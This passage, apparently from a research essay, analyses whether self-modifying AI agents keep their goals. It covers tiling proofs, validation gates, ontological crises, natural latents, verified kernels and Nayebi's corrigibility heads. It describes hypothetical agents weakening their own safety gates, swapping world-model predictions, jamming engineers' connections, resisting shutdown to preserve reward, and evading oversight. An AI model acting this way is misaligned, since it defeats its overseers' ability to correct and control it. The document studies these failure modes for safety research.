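Even if this is correct, a low average error is not enough to protect a goal. An agent that made a serious mistake at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would make only 20 mistakes in its first million steps, and its average error would tend to zero. But a single mistake could corrupt its goal if it led to a permanent rewrite. Demski and colleagues raise the related problem that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never observes all the consequences.

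One version of the manuscript's argument also requires the agent to explore, which means sometimes trying actions that don't look best. Exploration can undermine a tiling argument, because an agent that expects its later self to explore can no longer count on it to choose the best action. An earlier post, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, reports this problem for its own proof.

### The Gödel machine

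Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a self-improving program based on proof, before the work on tiling agents began. One part of its initial program acts in the world while another searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, software, environment and utility function. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now gives a higher expected utility than continuing to search for a better one. Schmidhuber called such rewrites globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function, because the proof accounts for the option of searching further.

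Because the proof must use the machine's existing utility function, the machine's goal has the same protection as the realistic agent's. But the Löbian obstacle still applies if the new program will also make changes based on proofs from the same axioms. To count on those later changes being good, the machine would have to assume that what its axioms prove is true. It could more easily approve a rewrite whose effects it can follow directly, such as a faster sorting routine that provably gives the same output.

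Useful proofs of this kind are also very hard to find for programs of realistic size. Recent self-improving systems therefore edit their code and check the results on benchmarks, without proving anything.

### What statistical tests can guarantee

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when an agent that keeps rewriting itself can still learn from data. Suppose the seed-bank agent uses X-ray images to predict which seeds will sprout. Its true risk R is the chance that it mispredicts whether a new seed will sprout. Each rewrite may change its hypothesis class, the set of prediction rules available to it.

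The important quantity is the capacity of this class. Wang and colleagues measure it by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples the class can label in every possible way. If the agent separates good seeds from bad using polynomials of degree d in one measurement, the VC dimension is d + 1. A class with very high capacity can fit almost any data, including noise, so a good fit is weak evidence of accurate predictions on new cases.

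Let 𝒢 be the set of all prediction rules in all the classes that the agent's way of modifying itself could ever reach. Their capacity condition is:

𝒢 is learnable if and only if VC(𝒢) ≤ K for some finite K

"Learnable" here means that, whatever the source of the data, enough of it will bring the agent arbitrarily close to the best rule in 𝒢 with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The limit on capacity must hold for all the reachable rules taken together. A class containing one fixed rule has a VC dimension of 0, but the union of all such classes contains every possible rule, so its VC dimension is infinite.

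In this model, the agent already makes a change only if it can prove that the change immediately increases its utility. But if the utility function also rewards capacity, the agent may keep raising the degree of its polynomial, with a valid proof of benefit each time, until no amount of data is guaranteed to be enough for it to learn.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose two gates. A change must pass both:

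- **Validation:** the new rule's error on a separate set of test data must be lower than the old rule's by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity:** the new class must lie inside a set of rules that the designers fixed beforehand, whose VC dimension is at most K(m), a limit that depends on the number m of training examples.

Here ε is the most by which test error is likely to differ from true risk for any rule in the fixed set, and τ is the improvement the designers require. Suppose ε is 0.02, τ is 0.01 and the old rule gets 30% of the test seeds wrong. The new rule must then get at most 25% wrong. The old rule's true risk is at least 28% and the new rule's is at most 27%, so the change lowers true risk by at least one percentage point. With high probability, this holds for every change the agent accepts, which limits the number of changes. If the agent starts with a true risk of 30% and the best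 rule in the fixed set has a true risk of 10%, it can accept at most 20 changes.

This guarantee protects the agent's ability to learn but not its goal. Wang and colleagues define utility separately from risk, and their model lets the agent change its learning algorithm, representation, architecture, computing substrate and rule for approving changes, but not its utility function. The goal stays fixed only because the model leaves out changes to it. Suppose a real agent made a change that improved its X-ray predictions by five points and also reversed the sign of U. The gates measure only the predictions, so they would let the change through. The agent would then identify living seeds more accurately and use that skill to destroy them.

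One could try to adapt the gates to measure how far the agent's actions depart from its goal instead of how often its predictions are wrong. The designers would then need reliable labels showing which actions serve the goal. The test situations would also have to come from the same distribution as those the agent will face, which is as hard to ensure here as in a transplant test. Even if the average error fell, the risk of a rare disaster could still rise.

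The gates also need protection. An agent has a reason to weaken a gate if doing so can increase its utility, and a second gate protecting the first would need protection as well. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate immutable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every new gate to preserve the same capacity limit. They don't claim to have solved this regress.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an agent whose base model is frozen. The agent can modify only a small component that steers the model and the software around it. Each change must pass a statistical test that remains valid whenever the testers stop collecting data. All changes share a fixed error budget, which limits how much small risks can add up over a long series of changes. With a budget of 5%, for example, the first change could use 2.5%, the second 1.25% and so on, so the total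 would stay below 5% after any number of changes. However, the tests can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces.

### Does this matter for agents that don't use proofs?

Few people expect a powerful AI to make its decisions by formal proof. Language models don't, and people rely on their own future judgement without proving it sound, so Löb's theorem does not apply directly to either. One could conclude that the obstacle affects only agents that nobody will build.

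Those who work on it reply that formal logic only makes a more general problem precise. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its models have to fit inside that world. Such an agent can't fully simulate a more capable successor. It has to accept some of the successor's conclusions because it trusts the successor's reasoning, which works much like its own.

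The later work gives this reply some support. Demski and colleagues avoided Löb's theorem by using probabilities, but they still had to assume that the agent judges its future choices accurately. Wang and colleagues replaced proofs about successors with tests, but they still needed a reason to trust the next gate. But only the logical version is an impossibility theorem. Nobody has shown that an agent with ordinary, well-founded confidence in its successors must eventually lose its goal. Such an agent has no guarantee that its goal will last, which matters most if it will go through thousands of changes.

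A designer could also avoid the obstacle by keeping one proof checker fixed and making every action of every generation pass through it. No generation would then need to trust the next, because anyone who believes that T proves only truths could conclude that every action serves G. But the checker could never improve, and no generation could be allowed to bypass it.

It would also have to keep checking proofs about the same G. In all these logical schemes, G is a sentence in a language that the parent and the successor share. If the successor adopts a new language for describing the vault that lacks the term "viable batch", T alone doesn't determine which sentence in that language the successor should have to prove.

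## Does a goal keep its meaning when the agent's concepts change?

Keeping the text of a goal intact is mostly an engineering problem. According to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, digital error correction could preserve a stored set of values almost without error for millions or even billions of years. But the text is only useful while the agent can tell what its terms refer to, and the agent can lose that ability when its concepts change.

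*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for a situation in which an agent replaces its ontology and its goal may no longer be well defined in the new one. The paper's example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If somebody gives the agent quantum theory, its new picture of the world may contain no clearly defined atoms. In that case, the utility function is still in memory, but it can't assign a number to any state in the new picture.

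A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since the set of possible perceptions stays the same when theories change. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises the values it receives through a reward channel, works this way. De Blanc rejects this solution because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

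### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent's action moves the model to a new state, and the new state produces an observation. A matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action x, and a matrix A contains the probability of each observation in each state. The old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁ have different states but the same possible actions and observations, because those depend on the agent's body.

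The old utility function U gives a number to each state in O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state s into a probability distribution over old states r. The new utility is then the average

U₁(s) = Σ_r φ(r | s) · U(r)

He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone has labelled the states. If the models are nearly the same, φ should be nearly a one-to-one match. He therefore adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones (it need not be a true inverse), and looks for the pair that best lets each model simulate the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, one can translate the present state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. Translated states should also produce nearly the same observations. So he minimises

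Σ_x D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_x D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and grows as the second gives less probability to what the first predicts. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the two observation terms, which matches neither his description nor the sizes of the matrices. The version here follows his description.)

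He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and stays in place if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several different local optima, and the best map from ten runs was:

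| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, one could also defend stopping one square short, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

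This goal is easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. Suppose the goal had instead been to stand on the third of the four squares, which is both third from the left and second from the right. In the longer corridor these are different squares. The same map gives a utility of 1 to new square 4, which is second from the right, and only 0.496 to the middle square, which is third from the left, although nothing in the goal favours counting from the right.

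The map is also less accurate around the middle of the corridor than de Blanc suggests. He observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true at the ends, but the middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, lower than its probability of becoming either neighbour. The error affects any goal that concerns the middle, but not the agent's predictions of where it will go, because it can make those with the new model.

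De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors or motors, if the models use time steps of different lengths, or if their states are continuous. In *What's a good ontology?*, srconstantin (2015) describes De Blanc's paper as a preliminary attempt and says much work remains to determine which changes to a model leave its answers unaffected.

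De Blanc imagines that programmers would write the goal in an ontology they understand and translate it automatically into every ontology in some large family before they switch the agent on. This clearly defines the changes the goal is meant to survive, which are all moves between ontologies in the family. The agent would have a defined goal after each change, but no theorem shows that it would be the goal the programmers meant.

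### Two maps that agree about the past

Suppose the seed bank has a room for testing whether seeds sprout, and the agent's goal gives 1 if the room is warm and 0 if it is cold. A new theory replaces these with three states. Every cold day so far turns out to have been in state A and every warm day in state C. The middle state, B, has never occurred. Two maps fit this history:

| New state | What the agent has seen | Utility under map 1 | Utility under map 2 |
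|---|---|---|---|
| A | all the cold days | 0 | 0 |
| B | nothing yet | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | all the warm days | 1 | 1 |

Map 1 treats B as equally likely to be warm or cold, and map 2 counts it as cold. Suppose the agent has to choose between two heaters. The reliable one would certainly put the room in state B. The other is more powerful but faulty, and would produce C with a probability of 0.3 and A otherwise. Under map 1, the reliable heater is worth 0.5 and the faulty one 0.3, so the agent should choose the reliable one. Under map 2, the reliable heater is worth nothing, so the agent should choose the faulty one.

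The agent could try state B to see how seeds respond. This would help if the goal were about sprouting, but it is only about warmth. De Blanc's method would choose the map under which the states behave most alike, and it would count every kind of behaviour, including kinds the person who wrote the goal didn't care about.

Stuart Armstrong, who proved the planner theorem with Mindermann, calls the general problem "concept extrapolation". In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he described cases ranging from a car in a slightly different colour, which is obviously still a car, to extreme changes of ontology, where it may be unclear what to do.

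### Natural latents

A proof that a goal keeps its reference would have to cover theories that nobody has thought of yet. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result of this kind for some concepts. It concerns latent variables, the unobserved variables that a model uses to explain its observations. The setup has two agents, Alice and Bob, who could equally be one agent before and after it changes its theory. Alice's model M_A has a latent variable Λ_A, and Bob's model M_B has Λ_B. Both latent variables explain the same two observations, X₁ and X₂.

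- **Agreement on observables:** the models give the same probabilities to the observations, so P(X₁, X₂ | M_A) = P(X₁, X₂ | M_B).
- **Mediation:** in each model, the latent variable accounts for everything the two observations have in common, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out Alice's variable, so Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.

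If the first two conditions hold, the third is necessary and sufficient for Alice to be sure that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whatever variable Bob uses. A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. For example, the temperature of still air in a closed vault is approximately a natural latent. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of the molecules in two well-separated parts of the vault. Either part reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, one part provides almost no further information about the other.

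The exact version has a short proof. Given any value of Bob's variable Λ_B, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. By redundancy they are also always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if they are constant. Each value of Λ_B therefore fixes a single value of Λ_A. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases only if each observation alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

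This result protects a goal U that is defined on Λ_A. If Λ_A = g(Λ_B), then U(g(Λ_B)) is the same goal in the new theory. De Blanc's agent could keep its region at the right temperature after learning quantum theory, even if the new theory does not include atoms, provided that the theory explains what the two parts of the air have in common. The result also removes the uncertainty about state B if observations from either half of the room always show whether it is warm or cold in the old sense, and both theories give the same probabilities to those observations. B must then count as either warm or cold, so it can no longer have a utility of 0.5.

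Real concepts rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version:

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here H is the average uncertainty left about Alice's variable once Bob's is known, in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). The error ε_med measures how far Bob's variable falls short of mediation, and ε_red is the most uncertainty that either observation alone leaves about Alice's variable.

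The worked example uses a biased coin, but the numbers are the same for a very large batch of seeds. Suppose every share of living seeds is equally likely at first. The agent plants 1,000 seeds and records whether most of them sprout, then does the same with another 1,000. The two answers nearly always agree unless the share is close to half, so ε_red is about 0.058 bits. The samples are independent given the true share, so ε_med is 0. The theorem guarantees that the true share determines the first answer to within about 0.12 bits.

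However, this error is an average over the situations the models predict. For a variable with two equally likely readings, an error of 0.12 bits could mean a perfect translation in 88% of situations and no translation in the other 12%. An agent may steer towards that 12% if those situations rank highly under its interpretation of the goal. The average error could therefore be small when the agent adopts its new theory and large once it has acted on that theory.

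### What the theorem leaves out

Some goals concern variables that aren't natural latents. An exact natural latent exists only if the two observations are independent given something that each of them determines. The share of living seeds in a large batch nearly meets this condition, but whether one particular seed is alive may not, if only one test can reveal it.

Agreement on observables is also a demanding condition. Agents usually adopt a new theory because the old one made a wrong prediction, and the theorem covers only observations on which both theories agree. The two theories must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂.

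Even when the right function g exists, the agent may not use it. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents still have the hard task of working out which words refer to which latent variables. The agent that came to define a viable seed by its colour may have an excellent theory of living tissue, from which one could recover the old meaning exactly, but its file would still refer to the dye.

The theorem uses deterministic variables, which the observations fix completely. An earlier version used stochastic variables, which can also contain random noise, and gave weaker guarantees. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that an approximate deterministic natural latent exists wherever an approximate stochastic one does, but it had a fatal flaw, according to a later note in the forum version of *Natural Latents*. A new proof, a "Redux" of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃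 Deterministic Natural Latent)*, appeared in August 2026. If it is correct, restricting the theorem to deterministic variables excludes fewer cases than it seemed to.

### Do values survive a new picture of the world?

People disagree about how serious these crises would be. One side points out that humans went on valuing one another after many of them concluded that people are made of atoms and have no immortal souls. On this view, losing your faith changes your beliefs but not your values, just as a child who comes home expecting a cake and finds that nobody baked one still likes cake.

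But in other cases, a value seems to depend on the agent's old picture of the world. Someone who objects to betting may find the objection hard to maintain after concluding that every decision under uncertainty is a kind of bet. A believer who thinks things are good only because God wills them can't simply drop God and keep the rest of the view. A robot that wants only to increase pleasant experiences might come to believe that nothing in its universe can have experiences. Its goal would still have a clear meaning, but every plan would have an expected utility of 0, so it might do anything.

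Defining real values as the ones that survive such changes would make their robustness true by definition, as would considering only changes that leave the goal in control of the agent. A designer would still not know whether a particular goal would survive.

Natural latents may explain part of this disagreement. People can recognize a sister by her face, voice or memories, and this redundancy makes the concept "my sister" likely to have a counterpart in any good theory of the world. "What God wills" may depend on a single source of evidence. But a concept can carry over perfectly and still lose its value. Someone who cared about other people because of their souls might stop caring after losing the belief in souls, even though they can still pick out the same people. The textbook agent is simpler in this respect because its utility function needs no supporting reasons.

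### A parliament that falls behind

A designer could give the mind a procedure for dealing with whatever is new, instead of translating a fixed goal. Benson-Tilsen uses the term "process value" for a value about how the mind should make decisions or modify itself. His example is the parliament from *Ah Motiva 2*, which loses control if it can't follow a new way of thinking. Other values in the mind can use the new thinking to become more powerful, and they have no reason to give control back to the parliament.

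The parliament might not notice this happening, because it could still deal with every question brought before it while the important decisions moved elsewhere. Banning the new way of thinking wouldn't avoid the problem either. Benson-Tilsen says a ban would require "Understanding Police", who would have to understand the new thinking well enough to recognise it behind decoys and false intentions.

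The seed-bank agent could face the same choice without any parliament. Suppose it invents a planning method whose plans describe the vault in terms that U lacks, so U can't score them. If the agent rejects every plan that U can't score, it gives up its best method. If it lets the method choose plans by the method's own internal measures, those measures determine what the agent does instead of U.

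Benson-Tilsen's argument assumes that the mind contains other values that could take over. This is plausible for humans, but an agent with a single utility function may have no other values unless new understanding brings its own goal-pursuits, which is the doubtful claim from his earlier argument. The argument also seems to assume that a process can govern only what it understands, which is too strong. Real parliaments rely on experts to regulate medicines that few members understand. But they need some way to tell which experts to trust, much as an agent needs some reason to trust a successor whose decisions it can't predict.

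### What keeps the rules for reinterpretation fixed?

If a goal needs a rule for carrying it into new concepts, the designer could put that rule in the value core. Benson-Tilsen came to count such rules as part of the goal anyway, and a designer could write down de Blanc's method in full. Another proposal would let the agent build any models but assign value only in its original concepts. This also needs a rule, because the agent must still decide whether state B is warm.

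A mind could end up with quite different goals depending on the rule it uses to reinterpret them when its concepts change. *Ah Motiva 2* describes a rule that treats a mind's abilities as signs of what the mind is for, so hands and eyes well suited to picking mangoes are evidence that mangoes are for eating. A corrigible mind would instead treat its present goals as its builders' flawed attempt to express something else.

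The argument for goal preservation partly explains what would keep the rule fixed. Suppose one agent has the rule that leads to map 1, and another has the rule that leads to map 2. Each considers switching to the other's rule before it chooses a heater. The first agent expects 0.5 if it keeps its rule and 0.3 if it switches, because its successor would choose the faulty heater. The second expects 0.3 if it keeps its rule and 0 if it switches. So both keep the rule they started with, whether or not it is a good one.

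It also assumes that the agent can still apply its rule, but the rule is written in concepts that may change. De Blanc's method, for example, requires the old and new models to share actions and observations. If the agent replaces its cameras, it needs a further rule for applying the first one to the new observations, and that further rule can stop applying in the same way. The agent can't use its current standard to settle this, because that standard has become unclear.

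One way to stop this regress is to write the rule as pure mathematics about models in a fixed format. The meaning of a matrix doesn't change when the agent revises its theory of physics, so this is probably the most promising starting point for a proof. But the rule would apply only to thinking done in that format. If the mind moved its important thinking to another format, the rule would be like the parliament that has fallen behind.

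A designer could instead require that applying the rule to its own text after a change of concepts gives an equivalent rule. This requirement excludes rules that undermine themselves but does little to identify good ones, because a rule that gives every unfamiliar state a utility of 0 could easily pass.

People could also decide the cases that the rule leaves open. The agent would ask somebody whether state B counts as warm before choosing a heater. This requires the agent to recognise that B is a new case, because an agent that had already classified B as cold would have no reason to ask.

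## What has been proved about protected values built in by design?

Asking people about the cases a rule leaves open works only if the agent keeps asking and accepts the answers. A designer could build the willingness to do both into the agent and put it behind a barrier that the rest of the mind can't cross. Software engineers have proved that some such barriers hold. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposed a small set of values that could go behind one and proved theorems about an agent that has them.

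### What a verified kernel protects

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and determines which memory each program may use. seL4 is a very small kernel, with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. In 2009 its developers published a machine-checked proof that the code does what its specification says, and in 2011 they added a proof of integrity.

A program running on seL4 can use memory or a device only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that grants particular rights. The designers write a policy that states which program may change what. The integrity theorem is, roughly, that a program can change only what the policy allows, whatever code it runs. This holds only if the initial capabilities fit the policy and give no program a way to obtain more.

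Suppose the seed bank's engineers keep U in memory that nothing else on the machine may write to. In the robustness claim, D then contains every program that could run in the surroundings, including hostile programs and ones the agent has yet to write. P requires the record of U to stay the same. The theorem is informative because D is very broad and can be described without mentioning U's survival.

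The integrity theorem depends on assumptions about the hardware. The processor must behave like the proof's model of it, devices must not write to memory behind the kernel's back, and the code that starts the machine must set it up correctly. In 2014, researchers showed that ordinary memory chips can break assumptions of this kind. A program could flip bits in rows of memory it had no right to change by reading neighbouring rows many thousands of times in quick succession. The theorem also doesn't cover the simpler options open to an agent that can act outside the computer, such as replacing the memory board or persuading a technician to install a different kernel.

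### What the core has to read

The computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a stricter property, noninterference, in 1982. For a core and its surroundings, it requires that

output(w) = output(purge(w))

where w is a sequence of commands from both, purge(w) is the same sequence without the surroundings' commands, and "output" is what the core puts out. Integrity restricts what the surroundings may write, while noninterference rules out any influence they could have on the core's output. The seL4 developers proved a form of noninterference for their kernel in 2013, although it doesn't cover information that leaks through timing.

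A core that scores plans has to violate this equation, because U can't rank plans without predictions from the world model M, which is part of the surroundings. The policy must therefore allow a channel from M to the core. A proof can show that information from the surroundings reaches the core only through this channel, but not that M's predictions are true.

Suppose M predicts 9,000 viable seeds with the cooling on and 200 with it off. If a fault swaps the two predictions, the core scores switching the cooling off at 9,000, and the agent warms the vault. The integrity theorem still holds, because nothing has written to U. A planner with aims of its own could swap the predictions on purpose.

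The engineers could give the core its own thermometer, wired so that no other program can alter its readings. But the core would then be protecting the temperature of the thermometer, and an ice pack placed on it would satisfy the core's goal. De Blanc raises this objection to defining goals by what the agent perceives.

The kernel can do more to enforce simple rules about the agent's own actions. Suppose only the core holds the capability that operates the cooling switch. The surroundings then have to go through the core to use the switch, so the core can enforce a rule such as "off only after someone presses the approval button" without relying on M's predictions. It can check directly whether the agent is following that rule, which it can't do for a goal about seeds a hundred years from now.

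### Corrigibility as a small core

Corrigibility is an attractive candidate for a protected core because much of it concerns the agent's next move. It also takes few objectives, and Nayebi argues in related work that the cost of aligning an agent grows with their number. He aims to meet five criteria that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. The agent should:

- shut down when people ask it to;
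- not stop people from asking;
- not try to bring about its own shutdown;
- build only successors that also respect shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

His model is a version of the off-switch game. An assistant can take an action at once, propose it and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The assistant can also send the person messages, and neither sees the full state of the world.

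The assistant's utility is a sum of five "heads", each multiplied by its own weight α. The last column gives the weights for an example.

| Head | What it scores | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | −1 or 1 | 10 |
| 2. Switch access | minus any change in the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | 7 |
| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | −1 or 1 | 6 |
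| 4. Caution | minus the average change in a set of auxiliary goals | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| 5. Task | how useful the result is | −B to B | 1 |

The second and fourth heads compare the assistant's move with doing nothing for one step. The auxiliary goals can include keeping the power supply intact or the switch within reach.

Nayebi wants the heads to work like the letters of a word in alphabetical order, where an earlier difference settles the matter whatever comes later. A weighted sum can imitate this if the gaps between the weights are wide enough. His conditions are:

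α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) α₅

Here c_min is the smallest nonzero penalty that the caution head can give. If penalties could be arbitrarily close to zero, the task reward could always outweigh the penalty for a sufficiently small side effect. To prevent this, Nayebi suggests rounding penalties up to the next multiple of a fixed amount.

Theorem 1 says that under these conditions every optimal policy waits, leaves access to the switch unchanged, tells no lies and has no impact on the auxiliary goals. Within those limits, it does the task as well as possible. The proof swaps each bad move for a good one and compares the worst case after the swap with the best case before it. With B = 1, c_min = −0.5 and the weights in the table, the comparisons are:

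- **Waiting or acting alone:** an assistant that waits scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at the task. One that acts alone scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3.
- **Truth or lies:** an assistant that waits and tells the truth scores at least 10 + 6 − 5 − 1 = 10. One that waits and lies scores at most 10 − 6 + 1 = 5.
- **No impact or some impact:** an assistant that waits, tells the truth and has no impact scores at least 10 + 6 − 1 = 15. With the smallest possible impact, it scores at most 10 + 6 − 2.5 + 1 = 14.5.

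The good move scores higher by at least 1, 5 and 0.5 points respectively. This holds however the person behaves, so the assistant waits even for someone who answers at random.

None of these comparisons involves the weight on switch access. In the proof, Nayebi assumes that waiting never disables the switch, and doesn't cover the case where a person approves a plan that disables it. For example, someone might approve new wiring for the vault without noticing that it bypasses the off switch. Nayebi also assumes that the assistant can always find a truthful message that has no impact. Useful plans usually change something, so the designers would have to choose auxiliary goals that harmful plans affect and harmless ones don't.

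Nayebi also proves that no single reward signal can meet all five criteria in every environment of a certain kind, and he presents the separate heads as a way around this result. In one part of the proof, the agent can take an action that permanently replaces its reward with a large constant. The hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues would take this action, but their realistic agent would have no reason to. Nayebi acknowledges that the five heads also add up to one number. The off switch is safe in his model because of what the heads reward and how far apart their weights are, not because there are five reward signals instead of one.

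### When the agent has to learn the heads

Theorem 2 allows for two errors. The first, ε_model, is the largest gap between the true utility and the version the agent has learned. The second, ε_ctrl, is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. If Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the three winning margins, then

probability of failure ≤ C · ε

where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃ and ε = ε_ctrl + 4ε_model. "Failure" means acting without approval, switching itself off, lying or having an impact on the auxiliary goals. In the example, C = 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2, so an error of ε = 0.01 limits the probability of failure to 3.2%.

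An ε of 0.01 is very small in this example, where the utility can range from −29 to 17. If both errors are equal, each can be at most 0.002, or one part in 23,000 of that range. Increasing a weight can widen a margin, but it also magnifies any error in the head it multiplies.

The abstract describes learning each head to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a limit on the error in every possible history. Suppose the learned utility is exactly right in 999,999 out of a million equally likely histories and 20 points too high in the last one. Its mean-squared error is only 0.0004, but ε_model is 20, so the theorem guarantees nothing. An agent that searches hard for high scores might well find that history.

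As a robustness claim, the theorem protects the assistant's corrigible behaviour under any human policy, any pattern of information and any planner whose results are close to the best possible. It does not cover the planner that looks for the smallest sum. It may also not cover a planner that skilfully pursues a badly learned utility, because Nayebi measures ε_ctrl by the true utility. The theorem therefore assumes most of what the first section called control.

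The first version of the paper described the framework as implementable and suggested ways to estimate each head in a language model, such as tests of factual accuracy for the third head. In the more cautious version in the 2026 workshop proceedings, Nayebi says the results are not a ready-to-use solution for current language models and leaves methods for learning the heads to future work.

### More than one round

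In a single-round game, the assistant has no future to protect. Theorem 3 extends the game to T rounds and discounts each later round by a factor γ, and the assistant can then have a reason to protect the heads themselves.

A reward for deferring to people can give the assistant a reason to disobey them. Suppose it expects that people will switch it off for good if it asks for approval today, but that they will have changed their minds by tomorrow. It gets 10 points for deference in every round in which it waits. The definitions don't specify what the deference head gives an agent that is already off, so assume it gives nothing. With γ = 0.9, the deference points from tomorrow onwards add up to 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 90. Acting without approval today loses at most 46 points, the whole range of the utility, and the assistant can go back to asking tomorrow, so it scores higher by disobeying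 today.

Nayebi's theorem excludes such cases by assumption. Let B_max be the sum of the first four weights plus Bα₅, which is the largest size a round's reward can have. Each of the three margins must then exceed

ε₀ = 2B_max · γ / (1 − γ)

which is the most that all the later rounds together could matter. The present round then always comes first.

This condition seems to require an extremely impatient agent. The third margin is |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅, which is less than α₄. B_max is more than 4α₄, because the first three weights must be larger than the fourth. So the third margin can exceed ε₀ only if γ / (1 − γ) is below 1/8, which means γ < 1/9. An agent with γ = 1/9 counts a seed lost next round as a ninth of a seed lost now, and one lost the round after as 1/81. The first of the weight conditions lowers the limit to 1/10. For the weights in the example, γ would have to be below about 0.0085.

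An appendix to the first version claims that raising α₄ can meet the condition for any γ below 1/3 when c_min is −1. But the calculation leaves out the requirement that the first three weights stay above α₄. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping rewards to a narrower range, but this would also narrow the margins. A single round can change the reward by at most twice its maximum absolute value, so clipping can't satisfy the condition once γ reaches 1/2. The 2026 version states the same condition.

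If the agent makes no errors at all and meets the condition, the probability of failure is zero for any number of rounds. With errors, the bound grows quickly, because it contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

For γ = 0.1, this factor is 1 for one round, 11 for two and 111,111 for six. To keep the same bound for six rounds, the agent's errors would have to be about 100,000 times smaller than for one round. Discounting causes this growth, as it did in the result of Tětek and colleagues.

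The second part of the theorem covers gradual loss of control, represented by a meter from 0 to 1. If no failure occurs, the probability that the meter ever passes λ is at most exp(−λ² / 2T). This bound is always less than 1, but for 100 rounds it still allows a 99.5% probability that the meter gets close to the top.

These problems come from adding up the safety heads over time. A designer could instead score those heads on the present round alone and add up only the task reward over future rounds. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* and *Corrigibility Transformation* use a related idea that works with nearly any goal and a single reward. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* describes a hypothetical "Please Shut Down" button, which the agent could ignore without penalty. For each action, the agent predicts the long-run reward it would get if it took the action and then refused all updates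 to its goal. That prediction becomes its reward for the action, whether or not it actually refuses, and it maximises this reward one step at a time. A small bonus for accepting updates breaks ties.

Suppose the seed-bank agent predicts a value of 6 for running the vault normally and 5.5 for spending part of the day jamming the engineers' connection. Jamming gains it nothing, because the prediction for normal running already assumes that no update gets through. So it runs the vault normally, and the bonus makes it accept the update. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, this makes a goal corrigible without sacrificing performance. The agent still has to predict accurately what would happen if no update got through, but it never lets that happen, so nobody can check those predictions directly.

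### Successors and benefits

Nayebi's agents can build other agents, and the fourth of the 2015 criteria requires those to be corrigible as well. The theorem meets this requirement by defining the action of building a successor so that the successor inherits all five heads word for word. The agent then doesn't have to prove its successors safe, which Löb's theorem makes difficult, but the inheritance is assumed rather than proved. A successor with new concepts could also inherit the same text and interpret "off switch" differently.

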